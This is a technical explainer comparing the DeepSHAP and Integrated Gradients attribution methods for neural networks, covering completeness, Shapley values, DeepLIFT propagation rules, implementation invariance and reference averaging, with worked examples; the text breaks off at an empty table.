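# DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients compared: speed, reference sampling and measured accuracy

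## What the two methods try to measure

DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients (IG), both from 2017, are methods for explaining a neural network's output on a particular input. Each gives every feature of the input a number, called its attribution, that represents the feature's share of the output. The attribution is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The features are pixels in an image, letters in a DNA sequence, and entries such as income or months since the last missed payment in a loan application. Attributions can help a developer check whether a model relies on an accident of its training data. They may also help lenders in the United States, who must by law state the principal reasons for turning down an applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed an attribution procedure for finding these reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among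 Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses that procedure as its case study.

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A classification network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one per input feature, each measuring how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount.

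### Saturation and the need for a reference

In a linear model, the gradient for a feature is its coefficient, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives exactly what the feature adds to the output. In a nonlinear model, gradients can miss a feature's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, gives the example of y = min(x, 1), which a network with a single ReLU can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so an attribution that relies on the gradient gives x nothing, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. The unit has saturated, meaning that small changes in its input no longer affect the output.

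Deleting features one at a time does not fix this. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a two-input version, in effect y = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so deletion gives each input zero importance, even though together they produce the whole output. The paper also shows that multiplying gradient by input can overstate a contribution. When the input to a ReLU with a threshold of 10 has just passed 10, the output is almost 0, but the calculated contribution jumps to slightly more than 10.

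Both faults come from examining the function at a single point. IG and DeepSHAP instead compare the input with a reference, an input that stands for "feature absent". Many papers call the reference a "baseline" or "background sample". In the first example, the output is 1 at the input x = 2 and 0 at the reference x = 0. IG averages the slopes along the straight line from the reference to the input. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues that replaces the slope at each nonlinear unit with the unit's total change in output divided by its total change in input. Both IG and DeepLIFT give x an attribution of 1, the whole change in output.

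The user chooses the reference, and that choice partly determines what the attribution measures. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues use the average frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence under study. They advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate the effect of the choice with the function x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½. With the reference (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because only x₂ differs between the reference and the input. Both results are correct, so two attributions may disagree only because they use different references.

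### Completeness and the Shapley value

In all these cases the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the reference. This property is completeness. For a model f, an input x, a reference x′ and attributions a₁ to aₙ, it reads:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Both methods aim for attributions that sum to f(x) minus the output at the reference. This property is called "summation-to-delta" in the work on DeepLIFT, "efficiency" in game theory, and "local accuracy" in the work on SHAP. With many references, the attributions should sum to f(x) minus the average output over the references. The attributions have the same units as the output the user chooses to explain, so the total for a logit differs from the total for the corresponding probability.

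Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but not how to split it when more than one feature differs from the reference. A rule that gave the entire difference in output to whichever feature came first would satisfy it. The best-known principle for choosing a split is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is a feature's average marginal effect on the output over all orders in which the features can be added. Adding a feature means switching it from its reference value to its actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, and the two features can be added in either order.

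| Order of adding | Output after one feature | Output after both | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | min(1, 0) = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | min(0, 3) = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | ½ | ½ |

IG instead attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller of the two, so only changes in x₁ affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. IG follows the Aumann–Shapley rule from the economics of cost sharing, which increases all the features together in small steps, whereas the Shapley value switches them on one at a time. A difference between IG and the Shapley value is therefore not evidence of an error in IG.

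DeepSHAP is meant to approximate the Shapley value, but the approximation can be wrong. On a small network that computes the minimum of two inputs, Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's usual rule for nonlinear units, the Rescale rule, gives all the credit to the smaller input, as IG does. With this reference, DeepSHAP would therefore match IG rather than the Shapley value. An approximation is still useful because exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, and a small color image has thousands.

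The argument for the Shapley value as a target is partly mathematical, since it is the only rule that satisfies certain sets of axioms, and partly intuitive. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). For that paper, Lundberg and Lee told participants a story about three men who share a profit equal in dollars to the highest score among them. The scores are 5, 4 and 0. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after, so his Shapley value is the average, $3. The second man's is $2 and the third's is zero. Lundberg and Lee report that participants' own divisions in this story, and in another about symptoms of an illness, agreed much better with Shapley values than with the output of DeepLIFT or of LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction. This is decent evidence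 about what people find fair, but it has less bearing on whether a set of numbers describes how a large network works.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well attributions match what the model depends on. Shanklin and colleagues call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately describes how the model behaves on the given input. Faithfulness is distinct from plausibility. If a model relies on something absurd, a faithful attribution will look absurd to a specialist, and one that looks plausible to the specialist will be wrong.

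Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows the true attributions for most real networks, as *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that compares attribution methods, points out. One can alter the input and see how the output changes, but the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between artifacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

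Explanations can also be tested for more than one property, and the results can conflict. Let y = 0.6·min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.4·x₃, with every feature at 1 and a reference of all zeros, so that y = 1. Suppose one explanation ranks x₁ as the most important feature and another ranks x₃ first. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the top-ranked feature is removed, and a larger fall is better. Removing x₁ leaves the output unchanged because x₂ alone keeps the min term at 1, while removing x₃ lowers the output by 0.4, so the explanation that ranks x₃ first scores better. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the top-ranked feature is kept, and a smaller fall is better. The output is 0.6 with x₁ alone and 0.4 with x₃ alone, so the explanation that ranks x₁ first scores better on this measure.

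Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three standard measures: these two and infidelity, which compares the sizes of the attributions with the output changes caused by random perturbations of the input. They trace the conflict to the idea of faithfulness itself. Attributions can be read as a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the features that matter, and accuracy means something different for each. They argue that only the intended use can determine which measure is right. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, also doubt that a single perfect evaluation exists. A report that IG is "more faithful" than DeepSHAP, or the reverse, therefore means little unless it names the measure.

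### The variants of DeepSHAP

A DeepSHAP result is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the algorithm the researchers ran. Lundberg and Lee introduced Deep SHAP in their 2017 paper as an adaptation of DeepLIFT that uses the mean input as its reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee later acknowledged that this description was too brief and informal to show exactly how the method differed from DeepLIFT. They also argued that for nonlinear models, a single mean reference is a poor substitute for averaging attributions over many references. Their extension, G-DeepSHAP (generalized DeepSHAP), does that averaging and can also pass attributions through a chain of models that mixes neural networks with decision trees and linear models. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019), the workshop version of their work, already compared each input with a distribution of references.

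In current software, which follows the later idea, DeepSHAP means DeepLIFT averaged over several references. DeepExplainer, in the Python library SHAP, averages over a set of background samples, and its documentation recommends 100 or 1,000 of them. DeepLiftShap, in the PyTorch library Captum, computes a DeepLIFT attribution against each reference and takes the mean. The genomics library tangermeme, in its *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, and the R package innsight, in *Deep Shapley additive explanations (DeepSHAP)*, define the method the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues were already averaging over shuffled DNA sequences before the method was called DeepSHAP.

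Despite its name, GradientSHAP is more closely related to IG than to DeepSHAP. SHAP's GradientExplainer computes what its documentation calls expected gradients, an extension of IG that draws references at random. The version described in Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* picks random points between the reference and the input, and also adds random noise to the input.

| Name | Core computation | References |
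|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Differences passed back layer by layer | Usually one |
| Deep SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee described it | Adapted DeepLIFT | The mean input |
| DeepExplainer, DeepLiftShap | DeepLIFT, then an average | Many |
| G-DeepSHAP | The same, extended to chains of mixed models | Many |
| IG | Gradients averaged along a line | Usually one |
| Expected gradients, GradientSHAP | Gradients at random points on many lines | Many |

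Published studies do not use the names DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP consistently. *ChromBPNet*, which presents a model of DNA accessibility, reports DeepLIFT scores but averages them over 20 shuffled references per sequence, which makes them DeepSHAP scores. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants*, a genetic study of Alzheimer's disease, reports DeepSHAP with a single all-zero reference, which amounts to DeepLIFT because there is nothing to average. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* uses 100 shuffled references and calls its method "the DeepSHAP implementation of DeepLIFT".

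The label "SHAP" is also ambiguous. In the benchmark *AGOP-IxG* (2026) it means DeepExplainer with 200 references, while in the figures of *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) it means GradientSHAP. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compares DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP. It includes neither IG nor DeepSHAP in its usual form, though it is easy to misread as a comparison of the two. The name of the software function and the number of references identify a method more reliably than the label in a chart.

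DeepSHAP and IG can be compared on speed, choice of references and accuracy. Speed here means how much computation each method needs before its attributions stabilize. References matter because if a study runs IG from one black image and DeepSHAP from a hundred training images, a difference in the results could come from the methods or the references. Accuracy is how close each method comes to a stated standard, which may be the exact Shapley value, an answer the experimenters built into the task, or the change in the model's output when features are removed.

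## How each method computes an attribution, and where they must differ

### Integrated Gradients

Let x be the input, x′ the reference, and α a number that runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. IG's attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's total change along it. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the slope times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). Integrating each feature's term separately gives that feature's attribution, so the attributions must sum to f(x) − f(x′). This argument requires f to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues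 note that networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions) and pooling layers meet this condition.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m integration steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)], for k = 1 to m

Every term is an ordinary gradient, so IG works on any differentiable network without changes to its layers. The sum introduces an error, which can be seen with a one-feature function from Sarpong and Commey, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with reference 0 and input 1. The output rises by 0.993, but almost all the rise happens early, and the gradient at the input is only 0.034. One step therefore gives an attribution of 0.034, ten steps give 0.766, and a hundred give 0.969. Taking each gradient at the middle of its interval, as Shrikumar and colleagues did when they ran IG, raises the ten-step result to 0.983. Sundararajan and colleagues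 advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′) and add steps if the two are too far apart. Large networks can need many more steps than this function does, which is the main reason IG can be slow.

### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT starts with two forward passes, one on the input and one on the reference, and records the value of every unit in both. Write Δ for the difference between the two values. The method then works backward from the output, using numbers called multipliers. The multiplier from a unit x to a later unit t is the contribution of x to the change in t, divided by the change in x:

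m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

Multipliers play the same role as gradients in backpropagation, the layer-by-layer procedure for computing gradients. But they describe the whole step from the reference to the input instead of an infinitesimal one. They are computed using three rules.

- In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. The layer's bias, the constant it adds to each sum, is the same in both passes and drops out.
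- At a nonlinear unit y = g(z), the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δz, which is (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′).
- Across layers, multipliers combine by a chain rule: m(x→t) is the sum, over all units y in between, of m(x→y) × m(y→t).

The attribution of feature i is its multiplier to the output times Δxᵢ. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) because each layer passes all the credit it receives back to its inputs. If a unit has a credit of 4 and its two inputs account for three quarters and one quarter of its change, the inputs get 3 and 1. Chen and colleagues prove by induction from the output backward that the total is the same at every layer. Their proof covers any chain of components, including decision trees, as long as the attributions within each component add up to that component's change in output.

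The Rescale rule's ratio becomes 0/0 when Δz is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient in that case, since the ratio approaches the gradient as the difference shrinks. The choice affects the attributions whenever two changes cancel. For example, in ReLU(a − b + 1) with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the ReLU's input is 1 both times and its gradient there is 1, so a gets 1 and b gets −1. IG and the Shapley value give the same result. Chen and colleagues' formula for G-DeepSHAP instead sets the ratio to 0, so both features get 0 if the weighted sum and the ReLU are separate models in the chain. Both answers add up to the correct total of zero, but the second misses the effects of a and b.

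Shrikumar and colleagues also recommend explaining the logit rather than the probability. Suppose a sigmoid converts x₁ + x₂ into a probability, and both features are 0 in the reference, where the probability is 0.5. At (x₁, x₂) = (50, 0), the probability is almost 1, and the attributions are about 0.5 and 0. At (100, 100), the probability is still almost 1, but the attributions are about 0.25 each. The contribution of x₁ to the logit has doubled, while its attribution for the probability has halved. IG gives the same numbers here, so the advice applies to both methods. With several classes, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

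For a set D of references, DeepSHAP's average of DeepLIFT attributions is

DeepSHAPᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) × Σ DeepLIFTᵢ(x, x′), summed over the references x′ in D

Lundberg and Lee's earlier definition uses the mean input as its only reference. It sets the multiplier of each small component to that component's Shapley value divided by the feature's distance from its mean. Averaging over references changes what the attributions measure but does not correct a faulty rule in the backward pass, so the comparisons below use one reference.

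### RevealCancel and the connection to Shapley values

DeepLIFT has a second rule for nonlinear units, RevealCancel, which treats increases and decreases separately. Take ReLU(a − b), with reference (0, 0) and input (3, 1). The feature a pushes the ReLU's input up by 3, and b pushes it down by 1. Under the Rescale rule, the ReLU's input and output both change by 2, so the ratio is 1 and the attributions are 3 and −1. RevealCancel measures the effect of each push with and without the other:

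- The upward push raises the output by 3 if it comes first, and by 2 if it comes second, for an average of 2.5.
- The downward push has no effect if it comes first, because the ReLU's output is already 0. It lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, for an average of −0.5.

These are the Shapley values of a and b. For the minimum of two inputs, Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller input, while RevealCancel splits it equally between them.

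Chen and colleagues use this resemblance to describe both rules as approximations to the Shapley value. Their k-partition approximation sorts the inputs of a nonlinear unit into k groups, computes each group's exact Shapley value as if the group were a single player, and divides that value among the group's members in proportion to their weighted changes. Rescale uses one group, and because the Shapley value of a lone player is the whole change in output, the rule needs no averaging over orders. RevealCancel uses two groups, sorted by sign. More groups would bring the result closer to the Shapley value, but the computation required grows exponentially with their number.

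RevealCancel's two groups are often too few to reproduce the Shapley values. In ReLU(a + b − 1), with reference (0, 0) and input (2, 1), both features raise the unit's input, so they fall in the same group. RevealCancel and Rescale both divide the output of 2 in proportion to these increases, giving 4/3 and 2/3, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. In practice, RevealCancel can also be more sensitive to noise. If a unit stays inactive because its input is only noise below a threshold, Rescale gives that noise no credit. RevealCancel may give it positive and negative credits, because it considers the upward and downward changes each in the absence of the other. G-DeepSHAP uses Rescale for neural networks, and the rest of this comparison does too.

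### One function written as two networks

Rescale depends on values inside the network, so its answer can change when the network is rewritten without changing what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a pair of small networks:

A = ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b))

B = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

If a is at least 1, ReLU(a) − 1 equals ReLU(a − 1), so A and B give the same output. If a is below 1, the input to the final ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function. Their output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

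For IG, the point on the line is (3α, α). The output stays at 0 until α reaches ½ and then equals 2α − 1. Both slopes are therefore 0 over the first half of the line. Over the second half, the slope is 1 for a and −1 for b, so the averages over the whole line are ½ and −½. Multiplying these by the distances 3 and 1 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. IG uses only the function's slopes, so it gives the same result for A and B.

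The Shapley value happens to be the same. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and b then lowers it to 1. If b comes first, the output stays at 0, and a then raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.5 for a and −0.5 for b.

The Rescale calculation differs between the two networks.

| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First unit on a | ReLU(a): input 0 to 3, output 0 to 3, ratio 1 | ReLU(a − 1): input −1 to 2, output 0 to 2, ratio ⅔ |
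| First unit on b | ReLU(b): input 0 to 1, output 0 to 1, ratio 1 | The same, ratio 1 |
| Final ReLU | Input −1 to 1, output 0 to 1, ratio ½ | Input 0 to 1, output 0 to 1, ratio 1 |
| Attribution of a | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
| Attribution of b | 1 × 1 × (−1) × ½ = −0.5 | 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |

Both columns add up to 1, so completeness holds in each, and checking the total would not reveal the error in B. That error comes from the final ReLU. Along the line, its input starts at 0, falls to −⅓ while ReLU(a − 1) is still 0, and then rises to 1, so the final ReLU is off for half of the way. The Rescale ratio uses only the two endpoints, so it has the same value as if the ReLU had been on throughout. In A, the input of the final ReLU rises steadily from −1 to 1, so the ratio of ½ is its true average slope.

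Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule, which holds for gradients, does not hold in general for ratios of differences. But their formula follows one quantity through each stage, so the intermediate differences cancel and the ratios multiply correctly. The chain rule fails only when a network combines several features, as these two networks do. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution.

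IG is therefore implementation invariant, unlike DeepLIFT with Rescale. RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both A and B, but its attributions are not guaranteed to match for larger equivalent networks. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the property matters because networks often have more parameters than they need, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function. Such networks make identical predictions, and their explanations should not differ. The attribution of 2 for a in network B is also wrong by the standard of the Shapley value, which DeepSHAP is meant to approximate and which depends only on the function. This is true even though a developer who wants to understand a particular network may care about its internal layout. Chen and colleagues accept the limitation. They suggest G-DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding scientific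 leads that deserve closer study. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer methods with guarantees, run until they converge, or models simple enough to read directly.

### When the two methods agree

A hand-built example proves that the two methods can disagree, but not that they often do. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, put the two methods in one framework that shows how they differ. They prove that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation, except that it replaces each nonlinear unit's slope at the input with the unit's average slope between its reference value and its actual value. Multiplying the result by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the attribution.

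For each route through the network from a feature to the output, IG multiplies the slopes of all the units on the route at each point of the line, then averages the products. Rescale averages each unit's slope first, then multiplies the averages. An average of products generally differs from a product of averages, but the two are equal if at most one of the factors varies. The methods must therefore agree if at most one unit on every route changes slope between the reference and the input. The units feeding into that unit then have constant slopes, so its input changes at a constant rate and its Rescale ratio is its true average slope along the line. Only the final ReLU changes slope in network A, while both ReLU(a − 1) and the final ReLU do in network B.

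Several kinds of model meet this condition. In a linear model, no slope changes, and both methods give the coefficient times the feature's difference from its reference value. Logistic regression, like any single nonlinearity applied to a linear function, has only one unit whose slope can change, so the methods agree for any reference. They also agree for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, because no path passes through more than one nonlinear unit. One example is a − ReLU(a − b), which computes the minimum of a and b.

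IG and Rescale give the same attributions for a deep ReLU network if it has no biases and the reference is all zeros. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies the value of every unit by α. No unit changes sign on the line from the reference to the input, so the gradient is constant along it and IG equals the gradient times the input. Rescale gives the same result because every unit is 0 at the reference, and the ratio ReLU(z)/z equals the ReLU's gradient, which is 1 for a positive z and 0 for a negative one. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, apply this principle by removing the bias from each layer. They prove that a single forward and backward pass then gives an attribution with the properties that otherwise require many IG steps. The argument fails if the reference is a gray image or a shuffled DNA sequence,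 even if the network has no biases.

IG and Rescale can agree with each other and still differ from the Shapley values. Without the constant −1, networks A and B both become ReLU(ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)). At (3, 1), IG and Rescale then both attribute 3 to a and −1 to b, while the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5.

Sarpong and Commey list another case, the limit in which the input approaches the reference. Both methods then reduce to the gradient times a small difference. This case has little practical use because people choose references far from the input to avoid relying on the local gradient.

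Outside these cases, how closely the two methods agree has to be measured. Ancona and colleagues compared them on handwritten-digit classifiers with four kinds of nonlinearity, a small color-photograph classifier, the larger image network Inception V3, and two movie-review classifiers. They found a very high correlation between IG and DeepLIFT on most models and concluded that DeepLIFT is usually a good, faster approximation of IG, especially for simple models. The clear exception was a movie-review classifier built as an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text word by word and controls its memory by multiplying signals.

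### Products and attention

The Rescale rule applies to functions of one input, so it doesn't cover multiplication, which has two. For f = a × b, moving from the reference (0, 0) to the input (2, 3) changes the output by 6. Along the line (2α, 3α), the slope for a is 3α, which averages 1.5, and the slope for b is 2α, which averages 1. IG therefore gives 2 × 1.5 = 3 to a and 3 × 1 = 3 to b, for a total of 6. If a backward pass has no rule for the product and uses the ordinary gradient at the input, the slopes are 3 and 2. It then gives 2 × 3 = 6 to a and 3 × 2 = 6 to b, for a total of 12, twice the change in output.

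The size of the error varies. For a product of two quantities, attributions computed from the ordinary gradient at the input add up to Δa × Δb too much, an amount that can be large, small or negative. With three features multiplied together and a zero reference, each feature gets the whole product, so the total is three times too large. Ancona and colleagues make the same point with ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), where their formulation of DeepLIFT loses completeness and IG does not. They advise against using that formulation on networks with multiplicative interactions.

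A correct rule for a single product is simple. The multiplier for each factor is the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. In the example, this gives 2 × 1.5 for a and 3 × 1 for b, the same as IG, and the attributions add up to the change in output for any reference. But software must include this rule explicitly, and a network can combine quantities in more complicated ways.

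Attention layers, the core of the transformers behind current language models, contain two multiplications and a softmax that the Rescale rule does not cover. An attention layer first multiplies two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to get scores. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with one weight for each position in the text. The layer then multiplies the weights by a third set of vectors, called values, to compute a weighted average. The softmax falls outside the Rescale rule because each weight depends on all the scores.

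The size of the error depends on how much both factors change. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the value it multiplies rises from 0 to 10, their product rises from 0 to 9. The ordinary gradient at the input assigns 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the weight and 10 × 0.9 = 9 to the value, a total of 13. The averaged rule assigns 0.4 × 5 = 2 and 10 × 0.7 = 7, a total of 9. A transformer repeats these operations in every layer, so errors can compound or partly cancel as attributions are passed back to the input words. A DeepSHAP result on a transformer is not very informative unless the software has rules for these products and for the softmax. IG uses ordinary gradients along the whole line from baseline to input and needs no special rule, so its total remains correct if it takes enough steps.

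Additions and concatenations (joining two lists of numbers end to end) are linear, so the linear rule handles them without error, although Sarpong and Commey also list them among the operations that break the link between Rescale and IG. If a library fails on them, the cause is its software rather than the method.

### Unsupported layers and the sum check

Ancona and colleagues show that programmers can implement DeepLIFT by registering a new gradient function for each kind of nonlinearity and then calling the software's standard gradient routine. The routine applies the ordinary gradient to every other operation. If one of those operations needed a replacement, the program gives no warning and returns plausible attributions that are part DeepLIFT and part gradient times difference.

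The problem occurs with max pooling, which passes on the largest of several numbers, as well as with multiplication. If the reference for max(a, b) is (0, 2) and the input is (3, 2), the output rises by 1, from 2 to 3. At the input, a is the larger number, so its gradient is 1, and multiplying this by the change in a gives an attribution of 3. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks and how best to handle maximum operations beyond using the gradient. They avoided pooling layers in their network for handwritten digits. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee gave a better rule for maximum operations, an algorithm that finds the exact Shapley values for M inputs in a number of operations proportional to M² instead of M × 2ᴹ.

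Completeness provides a test for such faults, because the attributions should sum to f(x) minus the output at the reference, or minus the average output over the references. For the product above, the sum is 12 instead of 6, and for the maximum it is 3 instead of 1. The same check works for IG, where a gap usually means too few steps, and adding steps closes it. In DeepSHAP, a gap larger than rounding error points to an operation without a valid rule. Adding references does not fix that, so the user needs to supply a rule, rewrite the layer or use another method.

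Correct attributions must pass the check, but incorrect ones can pass it too. Suppose f = a × b + c × d, with input (2, 3, 2, 3) and reference (0, 0, 4, 0). The output rises from 0 to 12. Multiplying the ordinary gradient at the input by each input's change from the reference gives 6, 6, −6 and 6, which also add up to 12, so these attributions pass. The correct attributions are 3, 3, −3 and 9. The gradient overshoots by 6 on the first product and undershoots by 6 on the second. Errors can cancel between references in the same way, so it is safer to compare the totals for each reference separately than only for the average. As network B shows, even a backward pass with a rule for every layer can pass the check and still depend on how the network is written.

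### Distance from the Shapley value, and a table of properties

IG avoids the faults of Rescale, but it can also differ from the Shapley value, as it does on the minimum of two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues describe both methods in terms of paths from the reference to the input. IG uses the straight line, while the Shapley value averages over all n! paths that switch the n features one at a time from their reference values to their input values. Every path gives a complete set of attributions that depends only on the function, but different paths divide the total differently. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, though averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, can do so too.

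IG and the Shapley value agree if the function is a sum of products, none of which contains the same feature twice. That covers linear models and a × b. They can differ when a feature enters nonlinearly. For a² × b, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), IG gives ⅔ to a and ⅓ to b, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. IG and the Shapley value agree on networks A and B by coincidence. On a network with one hidden layer and a single reference, DeepSHAP differs from the Shapley value by exactly as much as IG does.

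Sarpong and Commey compare attribution methods by the mathematical properties they satisfy. The table below gives their assessments of the methods discussed here. "Conditional" means that whether a method satisfies the property depends on the architecture, the propagation rule or a similar choice.

| Property | Exact Shapley | IG | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conditional |
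| Sensitivity: if only one feature differs from the reference and the output changes, that feature gets a nonzero attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conditional |
| Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Conditional | Conditional |
| Consistency: if a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its attribution does not fall | Yes | No | No | Conditional |
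| Symmetry: interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity: for a weighted sum of two models, the attributions are the same weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity: small changes in the input cause only small changes in the attributions | Conditional | Yes | Yes | Conditional |

Some of these entries are too generous. DeepLIFT is complete only if every layer has a valid rule, as the products show. Sarpong and Commey call DeepSHAP's completeness "conditional" because the method uses one pass where a full Shapley calculation needs many, but that reason concerns accuracy rather than completeness. Chen and colleagues prove that DeepSHAP is complete for each reference, and averaging preserves completeness, so the actual condition is again that the software has a valid rule for every layer.

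The dummy and symmetry entries for DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP are wrong, as networks A and B show. Subtracting B from A gives a larger network that outputs 0 for every input, so neither feature affects the output. Yet with reference (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the Rescale rule attributes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 to a and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 to b. If the network receives 3a in place of a, the input becomes (1, 1). The features are then trivially interchangeable and have equal values, but their attributions are still −0.5 and 0.5. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with Rescale as implementation-invariant and describe DeepSHAP as exact for stacks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed reference. Network B is such a stack and is a counterexample to both claims.

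The "no" for IG on consistency follows from Lundberg and Lee's proof that the Shapley value is the only attribution that has completeness and consistency and gives zero to features that equal their reference values. IG has completeness and gives zero to those features, so it must violate consistency wherever it differs from the Shapley value.

IG's entry for continuity also needs a qualification. IG is continuous if the model's gradient is, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps. For example, for min(a, b) with a zero reference, IG attributes the whole output to the smaller input, so changing each input by 0.01, from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1), changes the attributions from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The Rescale rule behaves the same way, while the Shapley values stay at about ½ each.

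## One reference or many

With one reference, DeepSHAP is the same as DeepLIFT, so this report has so far compared IG with DeepLIFT. In practice, most people average DeepSHAP over dozens or hundreds of references but run IG with only one. This difference can change the attributions even on networks where the two algorithms agree exactly for the same reference.

### Averaging attributions and averaging references

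A user with several references can either compute attributions against each one and average the results, or average the references feature by feature and compute attributions once against the mean. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 description of Deep SHAP uses the second method. Chen and colleagues prove that the first method gives the Shapley values for the whole set of references, and that the second in general does not.

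The proof is short. A Shapley value needs the model's output when some features are present and the others absent. With a set D of references, Chen and colleagues define that output as an average: keep the present features at their values in x, copy the absent ones from a reference x′, run the model, and average over every x′ in D. A feature's marginal effect is the difference between two such averages, which equals the average of the differences for the individual references. The Shapley value then averages marginal effects over all orders of adding features, and the two averages can trade places. Hence

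φᵢ(x, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ φᵢ(x, x′), summed over the references x′ in D

where φᵢ(x, x′) is feature i's Shapley value with x′ as the only reference. The mean reference fails because a model's output on an average input usually differs from its average output. In a linear model the two are equal, so there the shortcut does no harm.

Network A, ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b)), shows the gap. The input is (3, 1), where the output is 1, and the two references are (0, 0) and (2, 0). IG and the Rescale rule give the same numbers in every row of this table.

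| Reference | Output on the reference | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
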